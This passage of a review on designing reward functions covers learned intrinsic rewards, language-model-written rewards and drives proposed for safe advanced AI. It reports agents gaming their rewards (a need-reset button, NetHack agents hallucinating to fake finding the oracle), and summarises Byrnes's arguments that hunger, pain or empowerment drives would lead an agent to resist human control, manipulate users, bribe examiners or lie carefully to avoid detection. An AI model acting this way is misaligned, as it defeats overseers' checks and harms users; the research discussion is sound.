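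The researchers then changed the agent in the world with three objects. When they swapped left with right and up with down, the MAML and RL² policies did badly because they had learned which actions to take under the old controls. New agents trained with the learned reward still did well. The reward depended on where the agent went, so it was just as useful to an agent with different controls. It also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, which the MAML and RL² policies could not use.

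The same reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, although the researchers had developed it with agents that adjusted their policies directly. This is encouraging because Booth and colleagues found that people often fit a reward to one algorithm without realising it. But the test covered only one new algorithm in one small world, and the reward contained knowledge about A, B and C that would be useless or harmful in a world where B was the best object.

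### Four events and 1,560 training runs

Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* tested a reward found by search on a task not used in that search, and then gave the agent a way to cheat. Metoyer published the plan for the search and the main tests before running them, which ruled out choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.

The reward had the same form as Metoyer's earlier drive, but with one need for each of four events that can happen in almost any MiniGrid task: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and changing a door or box by opening, closing or unlocking it. Each need had three numbers, 12 in all, which set its weight, how fast it grew and how much its event relieved it. A weight could be negative, which penalized the event.

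One search tried 120 random combinations. The other also tried 120, but chose them with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws a batch of candidates from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. Metoyer trained three PPO agents with each candidate on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, and then retested the three best candidates from each search, for a total of 1,560 training runs. The chosen rewards were then tested on KeyCorridor, a larger version of the task in Metoyer's first study.

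The table shows the average success rate over training, with the number of runs that solved the task, out of 20, in brackets.

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% (8) | 0.3% (0) | 0.4% (0) |
| Novelty within an episode | 60% (17) | 0.6% (0) | 6% (0) |
| Best from random search | 87% (20) | 29% (3) | 30% (0) |
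| Best from CMA-ES | 84% (20) | 35% (8) | 46% (4) |
| Metoyer's earlier hand-designed drive | 90% (20) | 7% (1) | 77% (20) |

The CMA-ES reward beat the first three alternatives on KeyCorridor, as Metoyer had predicted. But it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, while the hand-designed drive solved it in all 20. In KeyCorridor, that drive rewarded the agent only for picking up a key and opening the locked door. In UnlockPickup, where it counted every pickup and every door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer's knowledge of the task therefore probably explains much of the drive's success on KeyCorridor, although the two rewards also differed in whether the need to open doors grew back.

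That second difference may matter because the CMA-ES reward gave 0.16 for the first pickup in an episode, 0.24 for the first drop and 0.10 for the first change to a door or box, and nothing for repeats. Metoyer had earlier found by hand that rewarding each event only once stops an agent from repeatedly dropping and picking up the same key. But KeyCorridor has several doors, and the agent may have used up its door reward on an unlocked one. Metoyer didn't test this explanation.

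The more sophisticated search had no clear advantage on the two training tasks. Its best three candidates scored higher at first than the best three from random search, but when retested, all of them did worse than before, while the random ones did better. With only three runs per task, some candidates probably scored highly by luck. Random search may also have been good enough because only a few choices mattered. Metoyer suggests that a good reward needed positive weights on picking up and on opening, and no regrowth in either need. If each of these four choices has even odds, 1 in 16 random candidates would have all four right, or about seven of the 120.

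#### A shortcut the search never saw

Metoyer then retrained agents with the CMA-ES reward in DoorKey and let the "done" action reset every need to zero. The average success rate fell from 83% to 14%, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Agents with no intrinsic reward had averaged 29%. The agents that could reset their needs earned 0.637 of intrinsic reward per episode, out of a maximum of 0.640, but mostly failed the task.

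Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights alone. They were all positive, so emptying every need at once was bound to be rewarded. The search could not select against this because the button did nothing during the search, so a reward that was easy to cheat scored as well as one that wasn't. Metoyer recommends including known exploits in the environments used for a search, though this could eliminate only rewards that fail in ways someone has foreseen.

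### Searching for the learning rule

An outer loop can also change how an agent learns from its reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) found a learning rule on toy problems that could then train agents to play Atari games with some success. In a successor, DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, the rule is a neural network shared by a large population of agents (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *disco rl*, 2025). The network receives each agent's rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent to learn from. The outer loop uses gradients to adjust the network so that the agents earn more reward.

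The agents also make predictions that have no meaning until the rule gives them one. Some became forecasts of large rewards, and others became forecasts of how random the agent's own behaviour would be. The first version of the rule, discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked on games with quite different images and controls. Adding more varied games to that set improved the rule.

DiscoRL uses the rewards set by each game's designer, so someone still has to choose what to reward. It may reduce the need for a separate bonus, since a better learning algorithm sometimes makes one unnecessary, as Rainbow did in several hard Atari games.

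A discovered rule also depends on the environments used in the search. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines an agent using DiscoRL with a teammate that is also learning. In tasks where the two divide up roles or share a cramped space, training together for a long time can make them adapt too closely to each other's habits.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained a learning rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks rather than designed by people. The networks determined how each game's state changed and which actions it rewarded. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the tests, including six made by people, but a DQN did better on all six. On landing a spacecraft, for instance, the new rule averaged 47 points, DiscoRL 94 and the DQN 188. Gaspard's agents were small and did not learn from images, which may have put DiscoRL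 at a disadvantage. Gaspard ran only one search, with far less computing power than DiscoRL used, so a longer search might do better.

Few studies compare search methods, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell whether a rule performs poorly because of the search method, the games or too little training.

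### Drives that nobody wrote down

An agent may explore without a novelty bonus if it has trained on enough tasks where exploring increased its reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents only to collect task reward, in gridworlds and in games like choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. The agents learned to seek information when the same situation recurred, so that a discovery stayed useful, and they could remember what they had discovered. If either condition was missing, the exploration disappeared. The researchers expected that agents would also need to consider distant rewards, but some explored even when they didn't.

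*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes a similar approach, PAPRIKA, which trains language models on attempts at many different tasks. This training is meant to teach a model to gather only the information it needs to solve a new problem, whereas a novelty bonus rewards irrelevant discoveries as much as useful ones.

It is harder to tell whether such an agent has acquired a drive or just a good strategy. *Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes agents that start in a room with few rewards and an object that gives none. Touching the object opens the way to a room with more rewards. The object's appearance and position keep changing, so the agents have to learn that unfamiliar objects in general are worth approaching. Several kinds of agent became attracted to the object. But the object always led to reward, like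 the cue that Parkinson's rats pressed a lever for. A stronger test would measure how long the attraction lasts in a world where objects open nothing.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates prey and predators whose drives are part of the reward functions they inherit from their parents. Those that obtain enough energy survive and reproduce. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for detecting a predator. In some runs they evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and other prey, and the attraction to other prey kept them in groups. They never evolved a fear of pits that injured but didn't kill them. A designer would probably have penalised all damage, but the harm from pits was apparently too small or too easy to avoid for a fear of them to spread.

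### What people still choose

A search can only find rewards that its designer has made possible. Metoyer's search could adjust the rewards for four events but couldn't add a fifth, such as opening a locked door, the event the hand-designed drive used. Alet and colleagues' language left out visit counts, learning progress and skill discovery. A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good one, but finding it is harder. People usually choose the learning algorithm too. Both of these searches used PPO throughout, and *Habitats* (2026), which evolves an open-ended population of reward programs, keeps the training procedure fixed in each environment.

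People also choose the training environments, which strongly affect which drives emerge. Zheng and colleagues' agents became curious about object A because its value varied widely between lives. If the object had always been worth −1, the same search would have led them to avoid it.

The outer objective is the hardest of these choices to delegate because it defines what counts as better. Alet and colleagues scored programs by how many different cells the agent visited, so their search for curiosity began with a human definition of exploration. Even the predator-prey simulation, which has no explicit score, depends on rules for how creatures gain energy and reproduce.

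*Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (Li, 2026) shows how a person can design the rule that produces the reward instead of the reward itself. Li's agent receives readings for pain, energy and spiciness, but isn't told which are good or bad. It predicts what it will sense next, and a fixed formula scores each action by how the prediction errors change afterwards. The score is 2.51 if the errors shrink from 2 to 1 to 0, and −0.76 if they stay at 2. The agent compares this score with the score for doing nothing, and learns to value actions that help its sensations return to what it expected. For example, it learned that an anaesthetic was bad for it, even though the drug reduced its pain.

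Li had therefore replaced the assumption that pain is bad with the assumption that a return to predictability is good. When Li changed the numbers in the formula but kept this new assumption, the agent's top-ranked action stayed the same at least 92% of the time, but reversing the assumption changed the top-ranked action every time.

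## Can the features of a reward be learned from people or language models?

Most hand-written rewards have the same limit as Metoyer's search, because someone first lists the features and then decides how much each one counts. Researchers have tried to learn the features too, either from human teaching or from the world knowledge in language models.

### Weights and features

A linear reward is the weighted sum of features from before, in shorter notation:

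r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. Learning the weights means finding out how much each listed feature matters, while learning the features means finding out what to measure. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) gives the example of driving, where people's choices between pairs of trajectories can show how much they care about avoiding collisions compared with keeping up speed, but only if the designer has already thought to measure both.

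The usual way to fit weights to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that the person chooses A is 50% if A and B have equal rewards, and 73% if A's reward is higher by 1. A program searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

Suppose a robot arm carries coffee across a desk, and the only features of its reward are the length of the path and the arm's height above the desk.

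| Route | Length | Height | Passes over the laptop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.0 m | 0.3 m | Yes |
| Right | 1.0 m | 0.3 m | No |

Both routes have the same reward, 1.0w₁ + 0.3w₂, whatever the weights are. Even if the owner chose the right-hand route a thousand times, the model would still give each route a 50% probability. Adding a third feature, equal to 1 above the laptop and 0 elsewhere, lets the model distinguish them, because any negative weight on it gives the route over the laptop a lower reward.

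The robot can also learn something false when a feature is missing. If the right-hand route were 1.2 metres long, the program could attribute the owner's choices to a preference for long paths, and the robot would then take detours on desks with no laptop. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot shouldn't have to interpret people through features that don't fit what they are trying to teach, and presents a method that learns rewards without a predefined list of features.

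### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

A neural network can compute a reward directly from positions and angles, but many different rewards fit the same few demonstrations. For example, someone who guides a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop or may prefer curved paths. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) therefore had people teach a robot each feature separately before showing it how to combine them.

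People teach a feature by giving the robot "feature traces". To teach closeness to the laptop, a person puts the robot's hand directly above it and moves the hand away until the distance feels safe. The person doesn't have to assign any numbers. The method assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, and that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one unless the person specifies otherwise. Any two points on a trace then give a comparison, so a trace of 31 points, about the average length in the experiments, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons. A network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the feature in place of the reward.

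Once the robot has its features, it can learn the weights from very few demonstrations, or from someone pushing its arm while it works. A push can also show that a feature is missing. The robot calculates the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the real push took much more effort, the person was probably trying to change something the robot doesn't measure, so the robot asks for traces.

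Bobu and colleagues compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning used a neural network that took the raw positions and any features the robot already had as input. They deliberately gave it varied demonstrations and more data points than their own method received. They chose the true reward themselves and measured how far each learned reward was from it at 10,000 possible positions of a seven-jointed arm.

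| Task | Who taught the features | Feature traces compared with inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Add one missing feature | Researchers | Closer to the true reward |
| Add one missing feature | Novices | Closer to the true reward |
| Learn one to three features from scratch | Researchers | Closer overall, with the clearest gains for two or three features |
| Learn one to three features from scratch | Novices | No reliable difference |

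The novices were 12 people with technical backgrounds who dragged a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic kept them out of the laboratory. They gave ten traces for each of three features. Each learned feature was much closer to the researchers' version than an untrained network was, but when the robot built its whole reward from these features, their errors cancelled out the method's advantage. The researchers blame the two-dimensional interface, and point out that the other method had expert demonstrations on a real arm. The participants also taught features that the researchers had described to them. Someone who wants a robot to be comfortable to work beside would first have to decide which movements are more or less comfortable.

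The network could also learn the wrong feature from correct traces. For example, if every trace led away from the laptop and upwards, the network couldn't tell whether the feature was distance or height. A full description of the arm and objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often learned accidental correlations among them. Bobu and colleagues cut the list to 36 numbers and trained each feature on either the 27 that gave positions or the 9 that gave the hand's orientation. The researchers therefore still had to restrict what each feature could depend on, even though people no longer had to write the feature itself.

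*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) instead asks people which of two objects they prefer, both overall and on a single feature. This doesn't help when people have no separate opinion about the features. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the bounciness or colour of balls in general.

### Shared features and personal weights

Developers of language models often ask people to choose between pairs of responses and then fit one reward to everyone's choices. If 51% prefer the first response to a question and 49% the second, a model that always gives the first will disappoint 49% of people every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose sharing the features and giving each person their own weights:

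r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and h is the person. Suppose one response scores 1 for detail and 0 for humour, and another scores 0 for detail and 1 for humour. If a person's weights are 2 for detail and 1 for humour, the rewards are 2 and 1, and the person has a 73% chance of preferring the detailed response. For someone with weights of −1 and 1, the chance is 12%, so the same two features can describe people with opposite tastes.

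In the real method, a network learns the features from many people's comparisons, so nobody has to name them. Each comparison is labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it. For a new person, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which is a much smaller problem. Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on the error, which implies that collecting more comparisons from the same people can't remove the error that comes from asking too few people.

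They tested the method with simulated people on about 61,000 pairs of responses. Each simulated person liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different people. The program didn't receive the 13 properties and had to learn its own features. Using 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each of 500 people it hadn't trained on, it predicted about 70% of their choices correctly. It was more accurate with thirty comparisons from each person.

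Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve it, apparently because features learned from everyone's pooled choices couldn't represent their disagreements. The general language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance with the ten comparisons in their prompts, though newer models might do better.

The simulated people suited the method unusually well because their tastes were weighted sums of a fixed set of properties, as the method assumes. In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human choices replaced the simulated people. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases after 50 comparisons. But Barreto and colleagues kept only the examples on which at least three of the eight or ten models disagreed with the majority, and each model reflected an average over many people. Neither test measured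 how well the method fits an actual individual.

A new person may also care about something that none of the original raters did. Changing the weights won't help then, for the same reason it didn't help the robot avoid the laptop. Barreto and colleagues suggest that designers could add hand-made features for qualities they agree on, such as safety and factual accuracy.

### Language models that write the reward

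A language model can supply features without a teacher, because its training data contain a lot about what matters in different tasks. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of a simulated environment, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions using variables it found in the code. Eureka trained a PPO agent with each one and scored it by a separate measure of success, such as running speed. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, along with a record of how each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 revised versions. A full search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, producing 400 candidate rewards for each task.

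One reward for turning an object in a robot hand had the familiar form:

r = 0.5 × (closeness to the target angle) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingers to the object) − 0.2 × (excess spin)

GPT-4 had chosen the three features, the formula for each and the weights. Over successive rounds it could change any of these.

The final rewards matched or beat those written by the environments' designers on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. When GPT-4 saw only the success score, without the record of separate terms, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. An agent also learned to spin a pen in a simulated hand after practising turning the pen to random positions.

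But Eureka's search was wasteful. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) shows that some of the candidates in a round were the same reward with different variable names. Eureka also based each round only on the best reward from the previous round, so one bad round could interrupt its progress.

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its program keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives a language model three sets of instructions. As an "Explorer", the model proposes unfamiliar terms, as a "Guardian" it makes cautious repairs to the best reward, and as an "Evolver" it combines two good rewards. After an open first round, the Explorer produces 12 of the 16 candidates. By the fifth round it produces none, and the Guardian and Evolver produce half each.

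*RF-Agent* (2026), another successor to Eureka, organises the candidates as a branching tree. It compares all methods using the same language model and the same number of candidates. On its scale, 0 is the result of training on a success signal alone and 1 is the result with the designers' own reward. The last column omits the cabinet-opening task.

| Source of the reward | Average over six tasks | Average over five tasks |
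|---|---|---|
| Environment designers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R²E did best on all six tasks, but most of its lead in the average comes from the cabinet task. The designers' reward achieved only 0.12 on that task, so R²E's score of 1.0 counts as about eight times the human level. On the other five tasks, its lead over Eureka is much smaller. More searching also helped, raising the success rate in a task with a pen and two robot hands from 39% after one round to 90% after five.

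*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka can refine a reward but can't determine what counts as good performance, because it needs an existing measure to choose between candidates. R²E needs one too, and better searching doesn't remove this limit. If the measure is poor, the search finds rewards that exploit it, and an agent can score highly while moving in the unnatural ways researchers saw in the simulated humanoids.

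Ma and colleagues replaced the measure with a person, who watched a humanoid learning to run and described what was wrong. GPT-4 then revised the reward accordingly. The resulting agent ran a little more slowly than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

The code can also be wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) finds rewards that are based on a wrong interpretation of the environment's variables or don't fit its programming interface, and a smaller number that give the agent too little guidance. Training an agent can expose these mistakes only when they lower the success score.

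### Language models that judge what happens

A language model can also judge events without writing any code. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used one to train agents for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. NetHack displays a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, such as "The door opens." The method has three phases:

1. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the better one, or neither.
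2. A small network learns a reward from these choices, again using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. An agent based on PPO plays the game and learns from this reward, alone or added to the task reward.

The language model never plays and doesn't need to know the controls. Before the third phase, the program sets low rewards to zero and reduces each remaining reward every time its message reappears in a game, as a count-based bonus does. The method therefore still includes a hand-designed novelty rule, partly to stop the agent from fixating on objects it can't use.

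Agents trained only on the judge's reward got higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. They fought more monsters and survived longer, whereas the score-trained agents rushed down to levels they weren't ready for. Two other tasks rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained with the task reward alone or with random network distillation never succeeded at these, while agents trained with Motif made substantial progress. In the easiest task of this kind, reaching the second level, random network distillation eventually did better than Motif.

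The judge's instructions changed what the agents did. Asking the judge to favour collecting gold led to 106% more gold, and asking it to favour combat led to 150% more kills, but asking it to favour going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents. Larger versions of Llama 2 also produced more successful agents, so a current model would probably be a better judge.

#### Finding the oracle by hallucinating it

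In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the oracle, who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained with Motif and the task reward succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agents almost never left the first level. They waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters. The agents then stayed near a monster without attacking until it happened to look like the oracle, which the program recorded as a success.

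This is wireheading, because the agent changed the input to the success check. Agents trained only on the task reward didn't find the trick. The agent had learned from the judge's reward to survive long enough to use it, although nobody had asked the judge to favour hallucinating. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour can produce bad behaviour when combined. When they counted only successes without hallucination, Motif still found the oracle, but less often.

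The wording of the judge's instructions also affected the agent's behavior. With a different prompt that meant nearly the same thing, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. The same change made no significant difference on the score task, so a designer who tested the prompts only on that task would not have seen that the wording could change what the agent did.

Later methods have extended both uses of language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes two of them. A 2024 method gets its feedback from models that can interpret images, and a 2025 method called CARD revises reward code partly based on preferences between whole trajectories.

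### Compared with choosing drives by hand

Motif's judge, Llama 2, favoured messages about opening doors, which Metoyer's hand-designed drive also rewarded. In both cases the knowledge came from people, but Metoyer got it by thinking about one task, while Llama 2 had learned it from text. Motif did well even when its instructions had no information about NetHack, and adding one sentence of hints improved the score considerably. The messages also came from recorded games played by an agent trained on the score, so they already covered situations a beginner would seldom reach.

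This knowledge gives learned rewards an advantage over a novelty bonus, which treats a new wall and a new key alike. A judge can reward finding a key before the agent has discovered what keys are for. The advantage depends on people having written about the task, whereas random network distillation works without any such descriptions.

People may also be better at choosing features than at combining them. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a human-written reward, the resulting reward did better than those produced by Eureka or the human alone, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but have more trouble turning them into a reward. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study had the same trouble with only four numbers to set. If this is right, it would be most useful for a person to list what matters and a program to find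 the formula and weights.

The person would still have to check the list. Motif calls its reward intrinsic, but by Barto and Şimşek's definition it is closer to a task reward, because a new game would need new messages and new judgements. It also has the same limitation as the coffee example, because the reward network's only input is the message. Two situations with the same message receive the same judgement, and most screens have no message. If a robot learned from captions like this, damage that the captions left out would not lower its reward, but a penalty based on a damage sensor would still apply.

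## Would human-like drives make an advanced AI safe?

A penalty tied directly to a damage sensor works much like an instinct, because the agent doesn't have to learn that damage is bad. Some leading AI researchers want to give advanced AI similar instincts about people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants companies to give their models "maternal instincts" so that an AI more intelligent than people would still look after them (Fortune, 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called this a simplified version of an approach he had advocated for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Critics mostly agree that an AI with such drives would be safer, but they doubt that anyone knows how to write them.

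### A fixed cost and a critic that learns

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that imagines where its actions would lead and chooses those with the lowest cost. The cost measures the agent's "discomfort", so a low cost plays the role of a high reward. It has two parts:

cost = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost is a fixed calculation of how bad a present or imagined state is. The critic is a network that learns which states tend to lead to high intrinsic costs later, much as a value function does for rewards. Suppose a kitchen robot can reach across a hot stove or walk around it. Walking uses energy, which has an intrinsic cost of 1. Reaching across has no immediate intrinsic cost, but the critic has learned that it often ends in a burn and estimates a future cost of 4, so the robot walks around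 the stove.

LeCun suggests many drives for the intrinsic cost. Excessive force or heat would count as pain, and a low battery as hunger. The agent would find it rewarding to meet new situations, influence its surroundings, spend time with people and see them happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds a cost for breaking hard-coded limits on behaviour. LeCun gave examples of such limits in the reply to Hinton, including not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

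The intrinsic cost can't learn, which LeCun intends to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The critic can learn, and *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in it to the influence of culture, norms and other people. However, LeCun also lets another component, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost to suit the task. The design therefore fixes what the drives are but not how much weight each one has at a given moment, so the configurator could turn down an aversion to people's pain until it no longer protected anyone.

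### Rewards that users can adjust

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a different proposal in a 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want rewards to come from things an agent can measure in the world, such as exam results, energy use or profit, rather than from people's judgements of what the agent should do. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or on a Spanish exam score for someone learning the language. Byrnes (2025) quotes the relevant passage in full in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

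The user would also report their satisfaction, and the network would adjust the combination to raise it. This is a form of the optimal reward problem, with satisfaction as the designer's score and the possible combinations as the candidate rewards. The approach is appealing because a little feedback could direct a lot of learning, since the agent would get most of its reward from measurements without asking anyone.

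Investors are now funding these ideas. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is worth $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). LeCun left Meta to start AMI, which builds world models. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

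### What could designers copy from people?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, suggests inferring the brain's reward functions and adopting the desirable ones for AI. People are the best evidence that a learning system can be both highly intelligent and kind, which is a reason to study what in the brain makes them kind.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked on this question for years. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. It produces nothing useful at birth and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem its rewards. A person and a squirrel may learn in similar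 ways, but the steering subsystem rewards a person for social status and a squirrel for burying nuts.

Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering subsystem could contain into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Does Byrnes expect it in future AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Kindness, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, awe | Only if researchers work out how it functions and persuade developers to include it |
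| Anything else a programmer might invent | Increasing a bank balance, designing a better solar cell | Yes, by default |

Kindness is in the second group because some people seem to manage without it. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science, make elaborate plans and correctly answer questions about ethics, but the answers don't motivate them. A developer could therefore build a very capable AI without any drive towards kindness, and leaving it out would save work. A drive to increase a bank balance is easy to program and would work as intended until the AI became competent enough to borrow the money or break into the bank's website.

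The first group may be smaller than the table suggests. Byrnes thinks an agent needs innate curiosity mainly early in training, because later it can learn that finding things out is useful. Rentschler and Roberts's agents learned to explore from task reward alone under the right conditions. If a capable agent doesn't need even built-in curiosity, developers have still less reason to study how human drives work.

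### Why kindness is hard to wire in

A mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its field of view, because the shape may be a bird. Byrnes points out that this reflex can't use the visual cortex. The cortex learns to see from experience, so the genes can't specify in advance which of its neurons will come to represent birds. The brainstem has its own simple visual system, with a detector for expanding dark shapes that the genes can connect directly to a circuit for running away.

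Designers of artificial agents face the same difficulty. Before training starts, a programmer can connect a penalty to the battery's voltage, but a penalty for deceiving people would have to connect to the agent's concept of deception, which doesn't exist yet. Once that concept forms, it may be spread across the network in a different pattern in each training run. A programmer could use a cruder signal, such as a smile detector, but this would respond to a photograph of a smile and miss the suffering of someone in the next town.

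People do care about others they can't see, so the brain must have some way around this. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains one possibility with the example of a large spider. Suppose an innate detector makes the sight of the spider unpleasant. If only the sight were unpleasant, a person could get relief by closing their eyes, and would learn that hidden spiders don't matter. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has a predictor that learns what usually accompanies the detector's response. The predictor can then make the thought of a nearby spider unpleasant too.

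Compassion might work in much the same way. Innate detectors for faces and voices would train a predictor while other people were present. When nobody was present, the predictor would still respond to thoughts about people but would stop learning. If it kept learning, a person who harmed an absent friend without consequences would gradually learn to feel nothing about it.

This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs much more evidence, such as detailed maps of the connections between neurons. If it is roughly right, adding "kindness" to a list of rewards would not be enough to copy a human drive, because the designer would also have to reproduce how the drive becomes attached to learned concepts. Copying only the desirable drives would also make human behaviour weaker evidence about how the agent would act, because nobody has met a person with compassion but no hunger, fear or pride.

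### What could a capable agent do with these rewards?

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that several of the drives LeCun proposes would work against human control. An agent that avoids hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to stop people from hurting it, and a curious agent has a reason to seek out new situations without asking permission. The drive to influence the world would encourage resistance to control even more directly, since it resembles a reward for empowerment. Limiting each drive would help only partly, because even if a full battery gives no further reward, the agent could still benefit from guarding against an empty one next year.

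People have these drives too, and most are decent colleagues. Byrnes argues that this is because people also have social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, so the safety of LeCun's design depends on whether its equivalents of those social drives would work. LeCun's paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby was happy or in pain. A network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

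Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it constantly. The network might score this scene very highly for happiness, company and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes doesn't claim that an AI would do exactly this. The general problem is that the network would have to evaluate scenes unlike any it had learned from, and the critic plans unlike any the agent had tried.

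Planning makes such errors more serious, because an agent that compares many plans tends to pick one whose cost it has underestimated, and the underestimate tends to grow with the number of plans. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 5, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 3.5 on average among 10 plans, and about 1.8 among 1,000.

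Silver and Sutton's rewards are open to similar objections. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise all day. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting more of it. Byrnes also doubts that choosing among combinations of measurements would help, because every combination might be dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it. The argument depends mostly on that premise, which Byrnes supports with examples but doesn't prove.

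#### Punishing lies or punishing getting caught

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because a program can punish only the lies it detects. The penalty sounds like a good idea only under the first description. Suppose each lie gains the agent a reward of 1, and the designer subtracts either 10 or 100 if someone catches the lie.

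| Behaviour | Chance of getting caught | Average reward, penalty of 10 | Average reward, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Careless lie | 50% | −4 | −49 |
| Careful lie | 5% | 0.5 | −4 |
| Very careful lie | 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

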